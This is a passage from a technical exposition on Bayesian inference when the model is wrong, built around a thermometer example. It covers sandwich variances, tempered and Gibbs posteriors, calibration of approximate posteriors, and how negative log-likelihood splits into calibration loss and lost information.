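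KL(θ) = ∫ g(y) log [g(y) / p(y | θ)] dy

It is the average extra NLL per reading from predicting with p(y | θ) instead of g. It equals zero if the two densities agree and is positive otherwise.

Each reading multiplies the posterior odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by p(y | θ₁)/p(y | θ₂). The logarithm of this factor averages KL(θ₂) − KL(θ₁), so n readings change the log odds by about n times that difference. Under regularity conditions, the posterior therefore concentrates on θ†, the value with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large.

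For the noisy thermometer in a room at θ₀, the divergence is 0.81 + (θ − θ₀)²/2, which is smallest at θ₀. The posterior therefore settles on the right temperature, but too fast. After 100 readings, the typical odds for θ₀ against a value half a degree away are about 270,000 to 1. With the right likelihood, they would be about 23 to 1. The analyst's odds are the fourth power of the correct ones because she divides squared errors by a variance four times too small. For the thermometer that reads too high, the divergence is smallest at θ₀ + 0.5, so the posterior settles there.

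### The sandwich variance

Two quantities determine the coverage in large samples. Let ℓ(θ) = log p(y | θ) for one reading, and define, with averages over real readings,

A = −average of ℓ″(θ†)

B = average of ℓ′(θ†)²

A is the curvature of the model's log-likelihood, and B is the variance of its slope. The log posterior falls by nA(θ − θ̂)²/2 near its peak θ̂, so the posterior is approximately normal with variance 1/(nA).

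The estimate θ̂ varies from one data set to another by a different amount. At θ̂ the slopes of all n readings sum to zero. Expanding that sum around θ† gives

θ̂ − θ† ≈ (average slope at θ†) / A

The average slope has variance B/n, so the estimate has variance B/(nA²). Statisticians call B/A² the *sandwich* variance, because with several parameters it becomes the matrix product A⁻¹BA⁻¹. The 95% interval contains θ† when the estimate is within 1.96/√(nA) of it, which gives

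coverage of θ† ≈ P(|Z| < 1.96 √(A/B))

where Z is standard normal. The sample size has cancelled, so more data cannot restore the coverage.

If the likelihood is right, A equals B, because the density p(y | θ) integrates to one for every θ, and differentiating that integral twice shows that ℓ″ + (ℓ′)² has mean zero over data from the model. Coverage is then 95%, in agreement with the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. For the noisy thermometer, A = 1 and B = 4, so the formula gives 67%, which is the limit of the third column in the table.

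*Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives an example with a larger shortfall. The data come from a logistic distribution with centre 1 and scale 4. A logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The model is also logistic, with unknown centre θ and scale fixed at 1, and the prior is flat. Because both distributions are symmetric, the closest parameter is θ† = 1, the true centre.

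For this model the slope is tanh((y − θ)/2), which lies between −1 and 1, and numerical integration gives A ≈ 0.119 and B ≈ 0.761. The ratio A/B is 0.156 and its square root is 0.395, so the 95% interval has coverage P(|Z| < 0.775) ≈ 56%. With 50 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.41, while the estimate varies with a standard deviation of about 1.04. Wang and colleagues simulated 500 such data sets and found that the 95% interval contained the true centre in 55% of them.

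The data are four times as spread out as the model assumes, but the interval is too narrow by a factor of only 2.5. Because the slope is bounded, a distant observation shifts the estimate no more than a moderately distant one. In a normal model the slope is unbounded, and the same fourfold error in scale would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 38%.

### What "the true parameter" means when no parameter is true

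In both of these examples θ† is a quantity the analyst wanted to know, but with the biased thermometer it is not. In large samples, her 95% interval contains θ† = θ₀ + 0.5 about 95% of the time and almost never contains the temperature of the room. Theorems that guarantee correct coverage under misspecification usually guarantee it for θ†, so anyone who relies on the error radius needs to check separately whether θ† is the quantity of interest.

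The closest parameter also depends on the measure of closeness. Suppose a room is at exactly 20 degrees and readings are recorded as deviations from 20. Nine tenths of them come from N(0,1), and the rest are contaminated and come from N(5,1). With a normal likelihood, the closest parameter is the mean of all readings, 0.5. Minimising the average absolute distance |y − θ| instead gives the median, about 0.14. Both differ from the true value of 0. Jewson (2026), in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, attributes the sensitivity of the KL-closest parameter θ† to the logarithm. Since −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, a few observations with very low density under the model can move θ† a long way.

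Comparisons between methods can therefore be hard to interpret. In another simulation, Wang and colleagues generated values on a square grid with a horizontal dependence of 0.1 and a vertical dependence of 0.2, then fitted a model that requires the two to be equal. They measured each method's coverage of its own closest parameter. As the grid grew from 20 × 20 to 70 × 70, coverage of the ordinary 95% interval for the shared dependence fell from 90% to 18%, while coverage for their method stayed between 90% and 92%.

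On the largest grid, however, both methods' intervals had an average width of 0.03, so excess narrowness can hardly explain the gap in their coverage. The sandwich formula also predicts a constant shortfall in coverage, whereas the observed shortfall grew. The ordinary posterior was probably centred away from the value used to score it. The logistic example is better evidence about width, because both methods have the same target there.

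### Counting the same evidence twice

A likelihood can describe each observation correctly and still be wrong about how the observations relate to each other. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even prior odds, and two reports, each right with probability p = 0.7, both answer "yes". If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and the posterior probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

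If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 0.7. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that the two reports look the same whether the second is copied or independent, so a rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy can't be right in both cases. The best compromise is the midpoint between the two answers, which is off by 0.072 in either case.

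In the thermometer example, if the analyst treats n copies of one reading as separate readings, her actual error variance is (n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the variance she states. Coverage falls to 87% with two copies and 27% with 32.

Bara tested this with a small language model that read short memos about a fictional company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total. Each memo's total differed from the true revenue by a random error that rereading the memo could not remove.

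In 300 simulated cases, Bara combined between 1 and 32 reports on a single memo as if they were independent. As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the root mean squared error rose from 0.96 to 5.47 times the stated standard deviation, coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 94% to 26%, and the average NLL rose from 5.57 to 18.63. When Bara instead spread 16 reports over 16 memos with independent errors, coverage was 93%, so using many reports is harmless if each adds independent evidence.

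Accounting for the memo that all reports share fixed most of the problem, but coverage still fell to 85%. The remaining error arose because the model reading the memo tends to make the same arithmetic mistakes each time. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between the reading errors of separate reports. Allowing for this correlation raised coverage to between 94% and 95%. Bara added this refinement after seeing the simpler version fail, though its parameters came from separate data.

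Comparing the wording of reports was a poor way to tell which ones shared a source. A program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations found 1.4 more groups on average when the explanations used different vocabulary, but only 0.04 more when the number of sources rose from one to four. These results come from one model and one kind of artificial memo, and Bara deliberately varied the wording, so they do not show how often grouping by similarity gives the wrong answer in ordinary use.

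### Raising the likelihood to a power

If the likelihood counts each observation too heavily, a natural repair is to raise it to a power ω below one, as the fractional posteriors of Cockayne and colleagues do. The power multiplies the curvature, so the posterior variance becomes 1/(nωA). This equals the sandwich variance when

ω = A/B

For the noisy thermometer, ω is 1/4, which turns the fourth power of the odds back into the correct odds. For the logistic example, ω is 0.156.

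The analyst does not know B, because it depends on the true distribution of the data. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* proposes to find ω by resampling:

1. Draw many new data sets of the original size from the observations, with replacement.
2. Compute a 95% credible set from each, using the current ω.
3. Count how many of the sets contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the truth.
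4. Raise ω if the proportion is above 95%, lower it if the proportion is below, and repeat until the two agree.

In a simulated quantile regression, the tuned intervals had 95% coverage for both coefficients with 100 and with 400 observations, and they were shorter than the intervals from the four competing methods. ω can also be chosen to match the information in an experiment or to predict accurately, but the resulting intervals may not have correct coverage.

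Raising the likelihood to a single power ω cannot correct errors that differ between parameters. Suppose an analyst measures the temperatures of two rooms many times with different thermometers and assumes an error variance of 1 for both, but the true variances are 4 and 1. The correct power is 1/4 for the first room and 1 for the second, so using 1/4 for both makes the second room's interval twice as wide as necessary. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* gives a more realistic example, in which a simplified likelihood treats all pairs of observations from a random process as independent and so uses each observation many times. The algorithm set ω to 0.015. The resulting posterior matched the full posterior for the process's mean but was wider than necessary for its variance.

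Raising the likelihood to a power also leaves θ† unchanged, so it doesn't correct the bias of the thermometer that reads too high. The resampling step treats the observations as independent, so an analyst who applied it to 32 reports on one memo would repeat the error she wanted to correct.

### Putting the sandwich into the posterior

Another approach estimates A and B from the data and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich variance. Unlike a single power, this gives each parameter its own correction. In *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023) object that this approach assumes the posterior is exactly normal, which can be inaccurate in small samples.

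They propose a posterior that acquires the right width without this assumption. Let m(θ) be the average slope of the negative log-likelihood at θ, and W(θ) the variance of the individual slopes, estimated from the data. With one parameter, they replace the log-likelihood by

−n m(θ)² / (2W(θ)) − ½ log W(θ)

and combine it with the prior as usual. Near the estimate, m(θ) ≈ A(θ − θ̂) and W ≈ B, so the first term is approximately −nA²(θ − θ̂)²/(2B). This is the logarithm of a normal density with variance B/(nA²), the sandwich variance, and there is no power to tune. Frazier and colleagues prove that its credible sets have the stated coverage in large samples, provided that the number of parameters is fixed, the closest parameter is unique and W estimates the slope's variance consistently. Dependent observations need a version of W that allows for the dependence.

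Wang and colleagues get the same variance by reweighting observations. For each θ, they find the most nearly equal weights that make the weighted average of an estimating equation zero, and use the product of the weights as the likelihood. Values of θ far from the estimate require very unequal weights, whose product is small. The estimating equation comes from *score matching*, which fits the slope of the log density with respect to the data. Score matching doesn't need the constant that makes the density integrate to one, which often takes too much computation to find.

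In the logistic example with 50 observations, the method's 95% intervals had 92% coverage, compared with 55% for the ordinary posterior. The remaining shortfall is consistent with the theorem, which applies to large samples. The method is also somewhat less precise than the ordinary posterior when the model is correct. In one such simulation, its average absolute error for one coefficient was 0.017, against 0.013 for the ordinary posterior.

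### Posteriors built from predictive rules

Jewson mentions a related line of research that starts from predictions instead of a likelihood with parameters. The analyst specifies a rule for predicting the next observation from the previous ones. She uses it to simulate a long continuation of her data, with each prediction taking into account the observations simulated so far, and then computes the quantity of interest from the real and simulated data together. The distribution of this quantity over many repeated simulations serves as her posterior.

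Suppose she has n thermometer readings and wants their long-run average. One rule predicts that the next reading follows N(m, 1), where m is the average so far. The reading numbered k changes the average by its prediction error divided by k, so the final average has variance

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + … ≈ 1/n

If the real errors have variance 4, this belief is too narrow by the same factor as the ordinary posterior, because the predictive rule is built from the same wrong likelihood.

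Another rule draws the next reading at random from all those in the record, observed or simulated. The resulting distribution, the *Bayesian bootstrap*, has variance s²/(n+1), where s² is the average squared distance of the observed readings from their mean. With many independent readings, s² is close to 4, and the interval has close to its stated coverage without any assumption about the size of the errors. But after a single reading, every simulated reading is a copy of it, so the posterior has zero width. The rule also does not correct any constant bias, and it counts copied reports as new evidence. An analyst who starts from predictions has to defend a different assumption, and her error radius is still only as reliable as that assumption.

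### Beliefs and decision rules

The *Gibbs posterior* is a generalised posterior that replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss ℓ(y, θ), which need not come from a probability model. It is proportional to the prior times exp(−ωℓ(y, θ)). When θ is the median, the loss is the sum of the absolute distances |yᵢ − θ|.

There is a good argument that such a distribution is a decision rule and not a belief about θ. Take ω = 1 and consider every distribution q that the analyst might state. For each one,

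(average of ℓ under q) + KL(q, prior) = KL(q, Gibbs posterior) + constant

where KL(q, r) is the divergence from q to r. The right side is smallest when q is the Gibbs posterior. So the Gibbs posterior is the best choice for someone who wants a low average loss and pays a penalty for moving away from the prior. Nothing in this calculation says how often θ will be in any given set.

With the same data, prior and ω, the probability an analyst states for a range of temperatures depends on whether she measures in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. An absolute distance is 1.8 times as large in Fahrenheit, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the exponent by 1.8 and, with plenty of data, makes the posterior narrower by a factor of about 1.34. A likelihood does not have this problem, because a density must integrate to one, which fixes its scale.

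Defenders reply that the ordinary posterior solves the same optimisation problem, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss, and that Bayesians who know their model is wrong also need a justification of this kind. They also require that updating on the data in two batches give the same result as updating on all of it at once. Gibbs posteriors satisfy this for any fixed ω, so the requirement cannot be used to choose ω.

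Choosing ω for coverage supplies the missing scale but gives up the property the defenders wanted, because the best ω for the first batch usually differs from the best ω for all the data. Frazier and colleagues concede that their posterior lacks this property and say the same of every existing method that calibrates Gibbs posteriors. The resulting posterior has approximate fixed-truth coverage for the parameter that minimises the expected loss, but it does not express a belief about that parameter.

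### When the model is right and the computation is not

Even when the prior and likelihood are correct, the program may not return the exact posterior. *Variational Bayes*, for example, approximates the exact posterior p with the distribution q from a simple family that minimises the KL divergence KL(q‖p). This divergence is large when q places probability where p has almost none, so q is often too narrow. If two parameters have a normal posterior with correlation 0.9 and the simple family treats them as independent, q's standard deviation for each parameter is 0.44 times the correct one, and its 95% intervals contain the true value 61% of the time.

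Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, estimate the coverage that an approximate set achieves at the observed data. If C̃(y) is the approximate set, they want

b(y) = P(θ ∈ C̃(y) given y)

computed under the analyst's own prior and likelihood. This is the exact posterior probability of the approximate set, so one cannot simply calculate it when the exact posterior is out of reach.

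They illustrate the problem with an approximation to the thermometer's posterior that keeps the prior but raises the likelihood to a power v. With v = 1/2, the approximate posterior is N(y/3, 2/3). Its 95% interval has 97% coverage on average, but b(y) falls from 98% at y = 0 to 94% at y = 3 and 86% at y = 5.

Their first method uses regression:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate data from the likelihood.
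2. Run the approximate method on the simulated data and record whether its credible set contains the parameter.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the probability of a hit from summaries of the data, and read it off at the observed data.

This works because, among simulated cases with the same data, the parameters follow the exact posterior, even though no one has computed it. Simulations can't reproduce the observed data exactly, so the fitted curve is used to estimate the coverage there. The same curve also estimates the coverage for later data sets without new simulations.

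The second method draws parameters from the approximate posterior, simulates data from each, and keeps the data sets within a chosen distance of the real one. It then applies the approximate method to those data sets and averages the hits and misses, weighting each by one over the approximate likelihood of the real data at the drawn parameter. The weights correct for drawing from the approximate posterior instead of the prior. A smaller distance brings the estimate closer to b(y) but leaves fewer data sets to average.

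Lee and colleagues applied both methods to a 40 × 40 black-and-white image of ice floes. The model's one smoothing parameter controls how strongly neighbouring pixels tend to match. The exact likelihood contains a constant that takes too much computation, so they replaced it with the constant for a grid whose opposite edges join up. The approximate 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 0.90. They estimated its actual coverage at 80% using regression and at 78%, with a standard error of 3 points, using the weighted method. In a related calculation for one-sided intervals, they found that 95% coverage required a 98% interval from the approximation.

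They also tested the regression on variational Bayes, using samples of 20 observations from a mixture of two normal distributions. Over 2,000 new data sets, the nominal 90% intervals for one of the centres contained the true value 71.9% of the time. For this model a slower sampling program could compute the exact posterior, so they could check each estimate of b(y). The regression's root mean squared error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 33 when using the nominal 90% as the estimate.

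Both methods take a lot of computation because they run the approximate inference hundreds or thousands of times, although the runs can proceed in parallel. Regression needs a few summaries that capture what matters in the data. It failed on a larger problem where the simulated data did not surround the real data, so the curve had to extrapolate. The weighted method becomes unstable when the approximate posterior is much narrower than the exact one, which is when an analyst most needs a warning.

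Neither method can detect a wrong model, because they simulate all their data from the analyst's own prior and likelihood. If the thermometer's errors have a variance of 4 but she assumes it is 1, b(y) for her exactly computed interval is 95% at every reading, but the interval contains the real temperature in only 78.5% of rooms.

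## What negative log-likelihood says about calibration

The analyst needs some true values of θ to discover that her actual coverage is 78.5%. For each one, she can compute the NLL of her stated belief. Miscalibration raises the average NLL, but so does a lack of information about θ, so she has to separate the two effects before she can use NLL to judge an error radius.

### The true distribution has the lowest expected NLL

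Suppose the truths come from a density p and the analyst states q. Her expected NLL is

−∫ p log q = −∫ p log p + ∫ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which does not depend on what she states. The second is the divergence KL(p‖q). Because log x is at most x − 1,

−KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(q/p) ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) = ∫ q − ∫ p ≤ 0

where the integrals run over the values with p > 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. A score with this property, that the true distribution and no other has the lowest expected value, is *strictly proper*.

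For example, if the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% has an expected NLL of 0.611 nats. Stating 50% raises it to 0.693, and stating 90% raises it to 0.765. Under some other plausible scores, stating the true probability doesn't minimize the expected penalty. If the penalty were one minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%.

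### Calibration loss and lost information

An analyst states different beliefs in different cases. Take all the cases in which she states one particular belief Q, and let P_Q be the distribution of the truths among them. Within this group, her expected NLL is the entropy of P_Q plus KL(P_Q‖Q). Averaging over the groups gives

average NLL = average entropy of P_Q + average of KL(P_Q‖Q)

The first term is the score she would get if she replaced each belief with the actual distribution of truths in the cases where she states it. The second is the *calibration loss*, which is zero exactly when her beliefs are calibrated given the stated belief. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits this way when the number of possible outcomes is finite. It also shows that P_Q has the best average score among all forecasts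 computable from Q, so no recalibration can improve her average score by more than the calibration loss.

Consider the wrong prior again, where true room temperatures follow N(0,4) and the analyst assumes N(0,1). Her NLL is 0.572 plus the squared error, which averages 1.25, so she scores 1.822. Each reading leads to a different belief, so P_Q is the correct posterior N(0.8y, 0.8), with an entropy of 1.307. The calibration loss is the difference, 0.515. The divergence between two normal distributions gives the same answer. If the actual variance is u, the stated variance is v and the means are d apart, it is

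½ [log(v/u) + (u + d²)/v − 1]

With u = 0.8, v = 0.5 and an average d² of 0.45, this is ½ (−0.470 + 2.5 − 1) = 0.515.

The entropy of P_Q also depends on how much of the data the belief preserves. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split it further:

average NLL = calibration loss + information lost + average entropy of the correct posterior

The middle term is the average divergence of the correct posterior from P_Q. It is the NLL counterpart of Tasche's grouping loss, which uses the Brier score. The table below applies the split to five beliefs about rooms whose temperatures actually follow N(0,1). The correct posterior has an entropy of 1.072, and the last two losses in each row add up to the amount by which the NLL exceeds that entropy.

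| Belief after reading y | Coverage at 95% | Average entropy | Average NLL | Calibration loss | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(y/2, 1/2), the correct posterior | 95% | 1.072 | 1.072 | 0 | 0 |
| N(y/2, 1), variance doubled | 99.4% | 1.419 | 1.169 | 0.097 | 0 |
| N(y/2, 1/4), variance halved | 83% | 0.726 | 1.226 | 0.153 | 0 |
| N(0, 1), ignoring the data | 95% | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0 | 0.347 |
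| N(y, 1) | 95% | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0.347 | 0 |

The belief with half the correct variance has a lower NLL than the one that ignores the data, although its 95% intervals miss the truth in 17% of rooms, compared with 5% for the other. Its centre is more accurate, which lowers its NLL by more than its overconfidence raises it. Comparing two systems by NLL alone can therefore favour the one with the less reliable error radius. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2021) calls NLL "a hybrid between performance and uncertainty measure".

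The last two rows have the same NLL, the same entropy and the same coverage at every level, but they need different fixes. Anyone who receives N(y,1) can read y off its mean and replace the belief with N(y/2, 1/2), which lowers the NLL by the full 0.347. The belief N(0,1) is the same for every room, so nobody can improve it without consulting the thermometer.

The remaining 1.072 is a minimum only for someone with a single reading per room. A second independent reading in each room would lower the correct posterior's entropy to 0.870. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado likewise argue that any supposedly irreducible uncertainty depends on what the forecaster can observe.

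### The NLL gap

The analyst cannot compute the calibration loss because she does not know the entropy of P_Q. She can instead compute the *NLL gap*, which is her average NLL minus the entropy of her stated beliefs. If her beliefs are calibrated, the truths are draws from them, so the gap is zero on average. With the wrong prior, the gap is 1.822 − 1.072 = 0.75.

For normal beliefs, the term ½ log(2πv) appears in both the NLL and the entropy and cancels, which leaves

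gap = ½ (average of error²/v − 1)

In the example, the squared errors average 2.5 times the stated variance, so the gap is ½ × (2.5 − 1) = 0.75. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (Sicking, Kister and colleagues, 2021) recommends the ratio error²/v for judging stated variances because NLL is "biased towards well-performing models". A forecaster with large errors and correspondingly large variances has a high NLL but no gap. The paper also compares the whole distribution of the ratio with the chi-squared distribution it would follow if the beliefs were normal and calibrated.

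The gap differs from the calibration loss by a difference of entropies:

gap = calibration loss + average entropy of P_Q − average entropy of Q

For the wrong prior, the gap is 0.515 + 1.307 − 1.072 = 0.75. It exceeds the calibration loss of 0.515 because the correct posterior is wider than the stated one. If the stated beliefs are too wide, the entropy difference is negative and the gap can also be negative. The belief with twice the correct variance has a calibration loss of 0.097 but a gap of −0.25.

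Language models are a large-scale example. They give a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so one can compare a model's NLL on human writing with the entropy of the text it generates. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. The model's NLL on human text was log 23.7 = 3.17 nats per word, while the entropy of its own long texts reached log 61.2 = 4.11, a gap of −0.95. Small mistakes accumulate as the model continues its own output, and the text becomes less predictable.

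*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same pattern in later models with up to 72 billion parameters, and on ordinary prose the gap shrank very slowly with model size. Lowering the temperature, a setting that concentrates each next-word distribution on its likeliest words, reduced the entropy and could close the gap, but it also raised the NLL on human text. If every prompt leads to its own belief, P_Q is the true distribution of continuations both before and after the change, so all of that rise is additional calibration loss. A developer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that calibration had improved.

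A gap in either direction does imply a calibration loss, and Braverman and colleagues show how large it must be at least. They raise the stated distribution to a power, rescale it so that it is a probability distribution again, and choose the power that gives the lowest NLL. This closes the gap and saves at least

gap² / (2V)

where V is an upper limit on the variance of the NLL under the adjusted distributions. The adjustment uses only the stated belief, so the calibration loss is at least as large as the saving. For language models, the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which is far too long to compute. For a normal belief, the power only changes the variance.

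With the wrong prior, the best power widens the analyst's variance from 0.5 to 1.25. V is then 3.125, so the formula guarantees a saving of at least 0.09, and the actual saving is 0.292. The remaining 0.223 of the calibration loss persists because the widened beliefs are still centred on 0.5y instead of 0.8y. The widened beliefs have no gap, and their 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of rooms overall, but in only 78% of rooms with a reading of 5.

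### Miscalibration that leaves no gap

Opposite calibration errors in two groups of cases can cancel in the gap, as they can in pooled PIT values. Suppose an analyst states a variance of 0.5 for every room in an old building and 0.4 for every room in a new one, where she has a better thermometer. Her errors are normal and centred on zero, but the actual variance is 1.5 times the stated variance in the old building and 0.5 times in the new one. The gap is then +0.25 in the old building and −0.25 in the new one, so it is zero overall if she measures equally many rooms in each.

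The calibration losses in the two buildings cannot cancel, because a divergence is never negative. If the actual variance is r times the stated variance, the loss is ½(r − 1 − log r). This is 0.047 nats in the old building and 0.097 in the new one, or 0.072 on average. Her 95% intervals contain the true value in 89% of the old rooms and 99.4% of the new ones.

This calculation assumes that the stated belief reveals the building. If she stated a variance of 0.5 in both buildings and the means did not reveal the building either, each P_Q would be a mixture of the two error distributions. The calibration loss would fall to about 0.009, even though the coverage in each building would not change. Most of the 0.072 would then count as lost information, because a user who sees only the belief cannot correct for a difference between buildings. Someone who knows which building a room is in should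 therefore compute the loss separately for each building.

The belief N(0,1) that ignores the data is a harder case, because neither its gap nor its calibration loss shows a defect. Its NLL of 1.419 equals its entropy. The analyst can tell that a better score is possible only by comparing it with the correct posterior, which scores 1.072, or with another belief that scores better than 1.419.

### From calibration loss to coverage

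A user of an error radius wants to know how often the error exceeds it. Negative log-likelihood limits how far coverage can fall below the stated level, but it does not measure that frequency directly.

Take the cases that share a belief Q, and let C be its 95% credible set. Let c_Q be the actual proportion of these cases in which C contains the truth. The divergence KL(P_Q‖Q) is the sum of three parts:

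- the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability c_Q and one that lands heads with probability 0.95
- c_Q times the divergence between the actual and the stated distribution inside C
- 1 − c_Q times the same divergence outside C

None of these parts is negative, so the coin-flip divergence is at most KL(P_Q‖Q). This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, by which two distributions cannot become easier to tell apart when one keeps only part of the information, here whether the set contained the truth. Now average over all beliefs. The coin-flip divergence is a convex function of c_Q, so its value at the average coverage c is at most its average value. It follows that

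c log(c/0.95) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/0.05) ≤ calibration loss

For a given loss, one can solve this numerically for the lowest possible c. *Pinsker's inequality* gives the simpler but weaker bound that coverage differs from 95% by at most √(loss/2).

| Calibration loss (nats) | Lowest possible coverage of a 95% set | Lower limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | 62% | 44% |
| 0.072 | 85% | 76% |
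| 0.021 | 90% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 93% |

With the wrong prior, the analyst's loss of 0.515 nats guarantees only about 62% coverage, while her actual coverage is 78.5%. The bound is loose because only 0.16 nats of the loss come from the overall proportion of misses. Another 0.04 come from coverage varying with the reading, and the remaining 0.31 from the true values being distributed wrongly inside and outside the interval.

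The bound is loose partly because it applies to every 95% credible set that someone might compute from the belief, and some of these sets contain the truth less often than the symmetric interval does. For example, the analyst could report a one-sided set that leaves out only values more than 1.163 further from zero than her estimate. This set also has a stated probability of 95%, but it contains the truth in only 74% of rooms.

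If the analyst knew the loss, she could restore the guarantee by reporting a credible set with a higher stated probability. With a loss of 0.515, she would need a set of about 99.99994% to be sure of 95% coverage, which would increase the radius from 1.386 to 3.5 degrees. A symmetric interval with a radius of 2.19 degrees would be enough, but she cannot tell that from the loss.

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for neural networks that approximate posteriors. It replaces the calibration loss with the average divergence of the correct posterior from the stated belief, which also includes the lost information. For the analyst who ignores the data, this divergence is 0.347 and guarantees only 69% coverage, whereas her calibration loss of zero implies exactly 95%. However, the paper's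 bound also limits the average deviation from 95% among cases with the same data, which is useful to someone who can see the data.

The bound works in only one direction, because good coverage does not imply a small loss. The flat belief within 1.459 of y/2 has exactly 95% coverage at the 95% level, but some truths fall where its density is zero, so its average NLL and calibration loss are infinite. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) derives a related bound on coverage for given inputs and notes that the bound is informative only if the estimated distribution gives enough probability to every region where the truth may fall.

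### Why NLL refutes calibration more easily than it certifies it

To certify coverage of at least 94% in this way, the analyst has to show that her calibration loss is below about 0.001 nats. This is strict because a small error in coverage barely changes NLL. Inequalities in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) put the coin-flip divergence at coverage c between 2(c − 0.95)² and (c − 0.95)²/0.0475. A shortfall of one percentage point therefore contributes between 0.0002 and 0.0021 nats. In the thermometer example, the analyst would have to measure an average NLL of around one nat accurately to the third decimal place.

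Even if the analyst knew her average negative log-likelihood exactly, she could not calculate her calibration loss without also knowing the average entropy of P_Q, the score after perfect recalibration. She can still use outcomes to show that a lower score is possible. If widening her beliefs lowers her average score by 0.292 nats, her calibration loss is at least 0.292 nats, so her beliefs are not calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado advise fitting such an adjustment on separate outcomes, because it can look better than it is when tested on the outcomes used to fit it. If none of the adjustments she tries lowers the score, one she did not try still might.

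Her misses also limit the calibration loss from one side only. By the coverage inequality, her 78.5% coverage proves a calibration loss of at least 0.164, so perfect recalibration would bring her NLL to 1.658 or lower. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same step to estimate how unpredictable an outcome is given the inputs. A model's NLL is always an upper limit on the average entropy of the correct distribution, and the coin-flip term tightens that limit. But to certify calibration, the analyst needs a lower limit on the entropy, which she can get only from assumptions about the process that produces the truths. In the example, the true average entropy is 1.307, well below the upper limit of 1.658.

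For an error guarantee at one level, it is more direct to count how often the credible set contains the truth than to compute NLL. NLL is still useful for comparing beliefs and choosing between adjustments, but the adjustment with the lowest NLL may not have the most accurate coverage. When Laplante and colleagues tuned their method on a simulated predator-prey system, selecting for low NLL produced more cautious credible sets than selecting for calibration directly, with coverage further from the stated levels.

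### Comparison with the Brier score and the CRPS

The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper for yes-or-no questions, but they weigh errors in small probabilities differently. The Brier score's calibration loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. Suppose a system assigns a 0.1% chance to a large error, and large errors happen 1% of the time. The Brier loss is 0.000081, less than the 0.0001 for predicting 50% when the frequency is 51%. The first mistake raises expected NLL by 0.014 nats and the second by 0.0002, a ratio of about 70. NLL is the better guide for a guarantee that large errors are rare, because a tenfold underestimate of their frequency is the more serious mistake.

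The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical quantities. If F(x) is the probability that the belief gives to values up to x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{θ* ≤ x})² dx

where 1{θ* ≤ x} is one if the truth is at most x and zero otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for the questions "is θ at most x?" over every threshold x. The result is in the units of θ, here degrees, which makes it easier to interpret than nats. With the wrong prior, the analyst's CRPS averages 0.657 degrees and the correct posterior's 0.505, so her calibration loss on this scale is 0.152 degrees.

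CRPS is much less sensitive than NLL to true values to which the belief assigns almost no probability. When the prior is right, the flat belief with infinite NLL has a CRPS of 0.413, only 3.5% above the correct posterior's 0.399. This lower sensitivity is useful if some true values were recorded incorrectly, since a single bad record can dominate an average NLL, but it is a drawback for someone who relies on the belief to rule out large errors.

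Bröcker points out that proper scores can rank two miscalibrated forecasts differently. In the thermometer example, the belief with half the correct variance does better on CRPS than the one with double the variance, 0.409 against 0.413, but worse on NLL, 1.226 against 1.169. An analyst who chose by CRPS would report 95% intervals that contain the truth 83% of the time, compared with 99.4% for one who chose by NLL.

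## Testing calibration with NLL when true values are known

An analyst sometimes learns the true value after forming a belief, for example when the forecast day arrives or someone measures the room's temperature with a better thermometer. Once she has collected enough such cases, she can test whether her NLL gap, the average NLL minus the average entropy of her beliefs, is further from zero than chance would explain.

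### The test step by step

1. Set aside cases that played no part in building or tuning the beliefs.
2. Compute the NLL of each true value under the belief stated for it, and take the average. This is the realised NLL.
3. Draw one simulated truth from each belief, compute its NLL under that belief, and average over the cases. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The mean of these averages is the reference NLL, and their standard deviation is its standard error.
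4. Subtract the reference from the realised NLL and divide by the standard error. If the beliefs are calibrated and the cases are independent, the result lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

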